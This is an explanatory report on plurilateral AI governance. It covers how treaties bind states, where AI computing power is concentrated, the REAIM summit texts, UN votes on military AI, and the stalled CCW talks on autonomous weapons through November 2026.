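# Plurilateral AI governance and the difficulty of applying rules to all states

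## What is a plurilateral arrangement, and why do states use one for AI?

A plurilateral arrangement is an agreement or institution that some states choose to join and that is not meant to bind the rest. Most international treaties, declarations and organisations that deal with artificial intelligence (AI), whether in war or in civilian life, take this form. The United States and China, which build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, often stay outside these arrangements or keep wide freedom of action within them.

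### Two states, some states, all states

A bilateral agreement has two parties, like the 1984 Joint Declaration in which the United Kingdom and China settled the future of Hong Kong. A universal arrangement, such as the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, is open to all states and intended to apply the same rules to each of them. It is still called universal if some states decline to join, and the United States has never joined that convention.

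Plurilateral agreements lie between these two types, and the best-known examples come from trade. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally accept all of its agreements, but a few agreements have a smaller group of signatories, according to the WTO's *Plurilaterals*. One of them, the Government Procurement Agreement, is optional for WTO members and opens government purchasing to foreign bidders. The US Trade Representative's page *WTO Government Procurement Agreement* lists 21 parties, counting the European Union and its 27 countries as one.

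Some lawyers define the word more narrowly. *Plurilateralism* (Dimitropoulos, Chen and Chaisse, 2025) reserves it for binding agreements on a single sector that a subset of members makes inside a larger organisation, and excludes informal coalitions. That definition fits the procurement agreement well, but it would leave out much of what governments have built for AI, which is often non-binding and outside any larger body, so the wider sense is more useful here.

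All three types already exist for AI. The United States has made bilateral deals with India and Japan, which *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) describes as ways to strengthen American industry's global market position. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, has 24 signatories, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The United Nations invited all 193 of its member states to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

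### From text to duty

Governments can agree on a text without taking on legal obligations to each other. A state that endorses a political declaration publicly supports its aims, and other states can embarrass it for ignoring them but cannot sue. Whether a text is legally binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, which the title alone does not settle. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal obligations, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, yet the Hong Kong Joint Declaration is a treaty.

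A binding agreement takes longer. The negotiating states first adopt the text, which fixes its wording, and each government that wants to proceed then signs it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's terms, but under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the state must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and in many countries it requires a vote in parliament. A state that missed the signing can usually join later by acceding, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

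A treaty typically enters into force only after a fixed number of states have ratified it, and only for the states that have consented to it (Samoa Ombudsman, 2022). The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, was adopted in 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. Once a treaty is in force for a state, that state has to comply, which may mean passing laws, changing military doctrine or regulating its companies. Enforcement is the last step and the weakest one.

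Inside a country, a court can order a company to comply and the police can enforce the order, but no comparable authority stands above states. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures when it finds a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, can veto them. Chatham House, a London research institute, concludes that the UN generally cannot override the political will of sovereign states on technology. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on other states, which can choose to protest, retaliate, or withdraw a benefit such as access to their market.

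States also control the earlier steps, often through the consensus rule, under which a forum adopts a text only if no participating state objects, so each participant has a veto. International law does not require consensus. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present, unless the same majority chooses another procedure. Many forums prefer consensus because it stops a majority from writing rules for a reluctant minority, and because a text that no major power has blocked has a better chance of ratification. The drawback is that the least willing participant limits what the others can agree on. Critics of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN text that covers AI, made this complaint, and Chatham House sees the same danger of a "lowest common denominator" in future UN talks on AI.

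Dropping the consensus rule has a limited effect because a state that is outvoted on a treaty can still refuse to ratify it.

A smaller group can still face a veto. The WTO's founding agreement, as quoted by the Global Solutions Initiative, a think tank, requires the whole membership to agree "exclusively by consensus" before a plurilateral agreement can be added to the WTO's rulebook. A state with no intention of joining can therefore keep the agreement out. Supporters of an agreement on easing foreign investment finished their text in time for a WTO conference in February 2024 and then, as Dimitropoulos and colleagues recount, had to ask the full membership repeatedly to include it. Founders of a free-standing AI arrangement don't need anyone's permission, which is one reason to build outside existing institutions.

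### Military AI and frontier AI

Governments negotiate about both military AI and frontier AI. Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, whether to sort intelligence or select targets. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, those that can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The categories overlap because the first is defined by who uses the system and the second by what it can do.

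Some systems are only military AI or only frontier AI. A drone that recognises vehicles with a small image classifier is military but not frontier AI, while a leading model that drafts contracts for a law firm is frontier AI with no military role. But if an intelligence agency licenses the same model to summarise intercepted messages, it becomes both, with no change to its code. This already happens in some form. In a June 2026 national security memorandum summarised by Tanner and colleagues, President Donald Trump ordered the US government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. The order presupposes that security agencies depend on commercial suppliers.

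Diplomats nonetheless treat civilian and military AI separately. The General Assembly confined the UN's scientific panel on AI to the non-military domain, so the panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of malicious uses of chemical and biological technology. The separation makes talks easier to start, but it also lets a government accept strict rules for a model in civilian use and none for the same model in its defence ministry.

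### Where the computing power is

The number of states in an arrangement is a poor measure of how much AI it covers. Developers train frontier models on very large clusters of specialised chips, and most of these clusters are in a few countries. The United Nations panel estimates that the United States hosts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and all other countries 10%. On these figures, an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover 90% of that computing power, while a treaty ratified by the other 191 UN members would cover 10%.

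These numbers are less certain than they look. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses public information on about 500 systems up to March 2025. The paper estimates that its data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though it considers the split between countries broadly representative. The figures for China are the least certain, and the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treats such figures as lower bounds because so little information is public. A machine's location also does not show who uses it, since customers abroad can rent it over the internet.

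Other counts provide a check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses customs and production records in *Geopolitics of AI* to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts chips by the companies that own them. Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer quoted in Li (2026), *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, spoke of computing capacity in general.

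| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location, March 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI computing power since 2022, by destination of the chips | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI for the US figure, Epoch AI for China |
| Computing capacity in general, September 2026 | 46% | 21% | Li |

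China's share ranges from a twentieth to a fifth, depending on the measure. The United States leads China on every measure, and by a wide margin on those specific to AI. Model production is similarly concentrated in the two countries, but the gap between them is narrower. US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the count the United Nations panel cites. Private firms made 91% of these models, so even the right governments would still need their companies to cooperate.

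The Netherlands and Taiwan matter more than you would expect from their computing power. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips. ASML, TSMC and the American chip designer Nvidia each have at least 80% of their respective markets. Arrangements on chip supply therefore need the Netherlands and Taiwan, while arrangements on model safety may not. Computing power is a poor guide to which states matter for military AI, because a state can build a dangerous autonomous weapon from a modest model and cheap parts. The list of states that matter is therefore longer and includes many with no frontier developer.

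### Breadth against depth

An agreement's breadth is the number of states that join, and its depth is how much they must change from what they would have done anyway. Breadth and depth tend to conflict because every demanding clause gives some government a reason to stay out, and drafters who want every state to join remove such clauses. A standard way around this is the optional protocol, a separate instrument through which willing parties take on duties that go further than the main treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection calls the result a "two-tier system". A plurilateral arrangement also lets willing states commit to more than others would accept, but often without a broader treaty underneath it.

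A plurilateral arrangement's small membership makes it possible to agree on demanding commitments but does not guarantee them. Pax Silica, for example, began with a non-binding declaration, which a state could sign without changing anything it did.

Speed is one reason to begin with a few states. A smaller group has fewer positions to reconcile and fewer parliaments to wait for. According to the International Trade Centre's *Government Procurement Agreement (GPA)*, the agreement was signed in April 1994 and entered into force in January 1996. The Vienna Convention took more than ten years to go from signature to entry into force. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of a small group, because the procurement agreement built on an earlier version. Still, leading AI models change within months, and rules that took ten years to enter into force would cover systems that nobody uses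 any more.

The other reason is shared interest. Dimitropoulos and colleagues observe that some cooperation is possible only within a smaller, more cohesive group. Scott and Pan, for instance, want the United States and its allies to exchange information about AI risks and vulnerabilities in real time. Governments would hesitate to give rivals a current list of their weaknesses, so if the scheme included every state, they would probably share little useful information.

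Supporters add that an agreement among a few states can lead to a universal one, and trade offers some evidence. In the 1970s, countries negotiated a set of agreements that only some of them accepted. According to the WTO, all but four of these became binding on every member when the organisation opened in 1995. But governments had other reasons to want WTO membership, and they had to accept the agreements to get it. No AI organisation offers membership that valuable, so small AI arrangements will not necessarily grow in the same way.

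Critics' first objection concerns legitimacy. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. A plurilateral arrangement does not legally bind these countries, but they import their chips and models from its members and so live with standards they had no hand in writing. Their priorities may also differ from those of the members. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own capacity first, while most other participants put safety first.

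A harder problem for frontier AI is that the states that matter most may not join. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it wishes, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. On this view, enforceable agreements are politically unfeasible for both at present, however many other states join. If the 118 missing countries joined an arrangement, it would represent far more of the world but cover little more computing power, whereas a deal between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the computing power but give those countries no say.

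## Which states have accepted rules on military AI?

More than 160 states have voted for United Nations resolutions on military AI, and several dozen have endorsed more detailed texts outside the UN. None of these texts is legally binding. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, already applies to armed forces that use AI, so the new texts mostly concern how governments should develop, test and supervise military AI.

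The main effort outside the UN is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Each of the three summits so far has produced a text for states to endorse.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, drew some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). It produced the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023). Endorsing states admitted that they could not fully foresee the consequences of military AI, and agreed to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. They invited each other to write national strategies and exchange good practices. They also noted that adopting AI too slowly may put a state at a military disadvantage. Human rights experts and academics complained that the text did not address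 AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

Both the United States and China endorsed the REAIM summit's call to action. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters reported more than 60.

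States went further at the Seoul summit of September 2024. In the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), they identified applications that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons and software that helps commanders make combat decisions. They acknowledged that responsibility can never pass to a machine, and called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. They also said that none of this should hamper research and development. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporting states. According to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, they included the United States but not China.

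Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed its declaration (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The number had risen to 40 by the end of the month, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45, about two thirds of them European. Even 45 is well below the number that endorsed each of the two earlier texts. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that the declaration was also the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

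| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 to just over 60 | yes | yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | yes | no |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | no | no |

### What the A Coruña text contains

Spain wanted the third summit to turn principles states had already agreed into "effective and tangible measures" (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Summit 2026*). The resulting Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) is more practical than its predecessors. Under it, states should make sure that people remain accountable for decisions throughout a system's life. They should train operators and commanders, and give them time to get to know a system before it enters service. They should also review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails and have a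 way of reporting incidents.

Many of the other recommendations come with a softening verb or a condition:

| Subject | Recommendation | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before use | assess legal, humanitarian and operational risks | "Consider" |
| Testing | include certification of systems | "where appropriate" |
| Confidence-building between states | take measures to avoid misunderstanding and escalation | "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate" |
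| National oversight arrangements | share information about them with other states | "where consistent with national security" |
| Visits to facilities | explore opportunities for them | "where feasible and consistent with national security" |
| Crisis communication | set up arrangements to prevent escalation | "Considering" |

The national security condition appears only where a state would have to show something to others. This matters because a government that keeps the details secret can claim to have trained its operators and tested its systems, and other governments have little means of checking. Each state also decides for itself what its security requires.

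The principle on human judgement is similarly flexible. AI systems that support decisions should "support, not replace" human judgement, but how much human involvement is appropriate depends on the operational context, the system's function, and human factors such as training and fatigue. A state could use this to justify close supervision of an airstrike but almost none of a missile defence system that has seconds to react.

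The A Coruña text also has no nuclear clause, although the Seoul text had one. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Hague summit set up, had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS finds that the A Coruña text took up only two of the commission's five core recommendations, and none of these three. It says this is because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and governments hesitate to pay for new institutions.

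### The American declaration

Alongside the REAIM process, the United States wrote its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it launched at the Hague summit and updated in November 2023. The South China Morning Post counted ten measures in the updated version. Endorsing states accept that their use of military AI must comply with international law and stay within a responsible human chain of command. They should also minimise unintended bias and accidents, and take precautions at each relevant stage of a system's life, according to the text reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

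By late 2023, 47 states had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but China had not, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The endorsers included Libya, which is not one of Washington's usual partners. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described Libya's endorsement as part of a growing consensus.

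The Declaration's present standing is weak. Its endorsers remain listed because endorsements do not need to be renewed, and the UN Secretary-General still cited it as a current initiative in June 2025. But although states acknowledged the Declaration in the Seoul Blueprint, the later A Coruña text omits it while mentioning several UN processes. The United States, which wrote the Declaration, has also turned against wider talks on military AI, most clearly in its votes at the UN in New York.

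### The votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopts resolutions by vote, so no single state can block one. In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea took military AI beyond the summits by proposing a resolution there. The front page of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024) lists the United States among the draft's sponsors. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 165 states voted for the draft and six abstained. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

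That resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Only 31 states sent any, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons, which have their own resolutions and treaty talks. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) infer that states either have less capacity to address military AI as a whole or have thought about it less. The Secretary-General recommended a dedicated UN process open to all states.

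The second resolution, in December 2025, passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against it, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The American delegation objected that the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

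The resolution it objected to provided only for a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva and a written factual summary, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. States held the exchange in June 2026, and it was the first UN gathering on the subject (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). By early November the UN had adopted the Dutch-Korean resolution for the third year in a row, South Korea's official news site reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

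Support was much lower when the Assembly turned to nuclear weapons. A separate resolution in December 2025, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it, and RSIS notes that every other nuclear-armed state abstained. The United States had endorsed a similar principle in Seoul fifteen months earlier. The vote shows that the nuclear powers would not accept this principle as a UN demand, although voting against a whole resolution does not prove that a government rejects each clause.

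### Why states stayed out

Delegates at A Coruña told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions concern in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland, as well as disputes over the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. The list of endorsers partly fits this explanation. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, co-sponsored the UN resolution of December 2025 but are not on Spain's list. However, Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed the text.

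The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, offered a different explanation. He said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted it. On this account, governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to observe them. This does not fully explain A Coruña, because nothing in the text stops a state from building or using a particular weapon. A government that feared one-sided restraint was probably thinking about what the text might lead to.

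Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones, which supports this reading. The Hague text mostly contained requests for states to learn and talk, while the A Coruña text contained requests that they consider appointing a responsible official and keeping records that could later be used against them.

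At the summit, China's delegation called for weapons to remain under human control and for the UN to have a role, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Its official statement was not hostile to the principles. The same article summarises the analysis of Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, who argued that China found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague, believed the framework would preserve Western states' lead, and wanted room to catch up. This is a journalist's analysis and may not be the government's reasoning. If Jin is right, however, the drafters could not have satisfied every government by rewording the text, because China thought it too vague and others thought it too specific.

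The United States stayed out even though more than half of the 45 endorsers are its treaty allies. This makes Jin's argument that Washington prefers to make rules in a small circle of allies less convincing. The country's stated objection to global governance and a wish to keep its military lead, which Jin also mentions, explain its decision better.

### The endorsers and the current wars

Few of the states now using AI in major wars have accepted the latest text. Ukraine endorsed it, but Russia did not. Russia also stayed out of the Hague text and voted against the first two UN resolutions. Israel is missing from Spain's list and voted against the 2025 resolution. The news site DailyAI reported in *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* (2023) that Israel and Ukraine were both using AI in their wars, and suggested that this was why neither appeared on an early list of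 endorsers of the American declaration. That list was still growing, so their early absence is weak evidence.

At A Coruña, Ukraine endorsed the most detailed of the three REAIM texts while fighting for its survival, even though Russia accepted nothing in return. This suggests that Ukraine expected no serious loss of military freedom. Many other endorsers, such as Luxembourg, Malta and Panama, are unlikely ever to field large numbers of military AI systems. The endorsements of Britain, France, Turkey and South Korea matter more, because these countries have large armed forces and their own arms industries.

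### Do the texts change anything?

Supporters usually expect these texts to restrain armies indirectly. Governments would first develop a common vocabulary, then write national policies in similar terms, and eventually have enough in common to negotiate law. There is some evidence for the first two steps. Kenya hosted regional consultations for Africa in 2024 and 2025, and UNIDIR (2026), the institute where Afina works, has published a collection of national policies and practices that came out of the 2025 regional meetings. At A Coruña, UNIDIR also launched voluntary guidelines for arms and technology companies, which it had developed with Microsoft and others. Buyers can write such standards into contracts without waiting for a treaty.

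The best evidence for the third step is the path from the summits to the UN. The two governments that founded REAIM also sponsored the UN resolutions, and within three and a half years of the first summit they had got states to discuss military AI in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues say the decision to hold that meeting could be a step towards a dedicated process. They also report a concern, recorded by the Secretary-General, that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the effort and undermine more inclusive talks. So far the summits seem to have helped the UN process more than they have hindered it, though UNIDIR's director has described REAIM as "at an inflection point" and no host for a fourth summit had come forward by the end of February 2026.

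Critics object that a state can endorse one of these texts and carry on as before. The texts set no deadlines and provide for no inspections. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the Seoul text would achieve nothing unless countries committed resources to it. The American record supports the critics. Between February 2023 and late 2024, the United States endorsed two REAIM texts, wrote a declaration and co-sponsored a UN resolution. After a change of administration, it voted against the next resolution and declined to endorse the next REAIM text, without breaking any legal obligation.

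Still, governments would have little reason to refuse the texts if they had no effect. The United States voted against a three-day meeting because of what it might lead to, and some states refused to endorse the text at A Coruña because its wording had become more concrete. Their caution suggests they expect endorsements to create pressure later from allies, parliaments or courts. That pressure falls mainly on governments that have endorsed a text and care about being seen to keep their word. It affects Russia much less, which endorsed none of the three summit texts.

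## Why is there no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Most governments that have taken a position want binding rules on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. But they have spent thirteen years discussing these weapons in a forum where any one state can block a decision. That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China. The convention is a framework, and its rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, are in five protocols, as Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) explains. Supporters of a treaty want a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons.

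### From informal meetings to an agreed text

In 2013, the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts. They held one in each of the next three years and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban* reports that Russia and a few other countries later stopped some parties from raising the talks to a higher level.

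A review conference in December 2021 ended without a conclusive agreement. Austria, New Zealand and many other parties had called for a total ban, which Russia and the United States opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the group's report (GGE on LAWS, 2022). At one meeting in 2022, Russia held up basic procedural decisions for two days, until the Brazilian chair made the talks informal. The group's July 2022 report contained no prohibitions or regulations, although every proposal except Russia's had recommended both, according to *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

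The talks became more productive after 2023, when the parties asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for both treaties and non-binding texts, so states that disagreed about a treaty could still work on its possible contents. The experts met formally for 30 days over the next three years, and from the second session onwards they worked on a draft by their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026.

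The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, agreeing for the first time on a working description of the weapons under discussion. The version in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record that the final wording refers to what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. Under this reading, a weapon can fall outside the description if soldiers have picked the specific group of targets it is sent against, such as a particular formation, but the description applies if they specify only a class of targets and the weapon chooses among them.

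The experts also agreed that compliance with the law of war requires human control and judgement, and they listed measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. But there was less consensus than the agreed wording suggests. Several governments thought the result too weak. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting later that month that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey accepted the text only after declaring that it created no new obligations, that every "must" in it restated duties a state already had, and that the work should not lead to a binding treaty.

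### Prohibitions and restrictions

Most proposals for a treaty take a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons altogether and allow the rest under conditions. For example, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, proposes that states ban systems designed or used to target people directly. States could use other systems only against objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out attacks on a school that soldiers have occupied, because the school is a target only while they use it, and a machine could easily misjudge when that use has ended.

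Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would also prohibit systems whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). France told the preparatory meeting that the experts' report confirmed the two-tier approach. But when the experts began their last session, the ICRC was still asking states to add elements including its central prohibition, on targeting people.

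The underlying dispute is whether states need new law at all. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. According to the legal news site Jurist, most governments at the November conference held that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Better technology might settle part of this disagreement, since a sufficiently accurate weapon could comply with the existing rules on sparing civilians. Such a weapon would still not satisfy the ICRC, whose legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong in itself. Hinds also argued that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

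### The votes in New York

Most states in the UN General Assembly have voted for action on autonomous weapons. The first resolution passed in committee in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, and the second passed in 2024 by 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. In 2025, support fell to 156 votes, with 5 against and 8 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, opposed the third alongside Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Israel, according to ELECTE's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*, a software vendor's newsletter. On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the CCW's review conference, 163 countries voted for a new resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament (Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026)).

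A vote for these resolutions is weaker than a commitment to a treaty. The UN General Assembly's 2025 text, for example, only called on CCW parties to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots separately counts support for a binding instrument. Edwards reports its worldwide figure as 130 countries, with about a dozen opposed. Halfway through the review conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Even 98 is more than three quarters of the CCW's membership. If all 128 parties took part in a treaty conference, 86 votes would be enough to adopt a text under the Vienna Convention's two-thirds rule.

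### Five days in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with two plans for a treaty to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028.

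Russia held up the conference before delegates could discuss either plan. The previous week, two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had refused to consent unless observer organisations spoke only in a single slot at the end of the day and avoided "politicised" statements. If any party complained that an observer had broken these conditions, the whole slot would end. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the main target was the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Ireland objected that the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States, which would side with Russia on the treaty itself, also objected to the conditions.

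Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the opening Monday in a dispute over the same question, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). CCW members cannot outvote a state, even on an agenda. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that delegates got around the block by meeting informally, without the EU and other observers. They had done the same in November 2024 after a similar Russian objection, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). Informal meetings let the talks continue but make it harder for the public to see which government objects to what.

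Once the talks began, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The United States proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording then weakened in stages. It appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but news reports describe the same outcome.

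| Time | Wording under discussion | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | a treaty with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | no agreement on the task or the type of text |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol" | a treaty that would mostly spell out existing law |
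| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | a mixed text |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | two-tier content, with legal status undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | content and legal status both undecided |

The last change removed "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which supporters had still hoped to keep. "Negotiate" would have made clear to governments that they were bargaining over commitments, and "prohibitions and restrictions" would have made the two-tier approach the starting point. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil,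 Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Under the deal, the experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Their recommendation requires consensus, so the states that blocked a negotiating mandate can also block a protocol.

### What the governments wanted

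Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also said that the CCW was the best forum for discussing autonomous weapons and that discussing them elsewhere would be counterproductive.

The United States was more willing to keep working on the details. Its delegation praised the experts' report and asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. It wanted the experts to explain how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Some of this work would be useful with or without a treaty, since armed forces need to know how a general rule on distinguishing soldiers from civilians applies to a machine. But the American proposal in November would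 have postponed the question of a treaty until at least 2031. According to Stanciuc, the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. The Associated Press, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), attributes both countries' resistance to a wish for fewer restrictions on developing such weapons.

China said less. In September it supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. This does not commit China to supporting or opposing a treaty. China had no need to make its position clearer while Russia and the United States were blocking a negotiating mandate.

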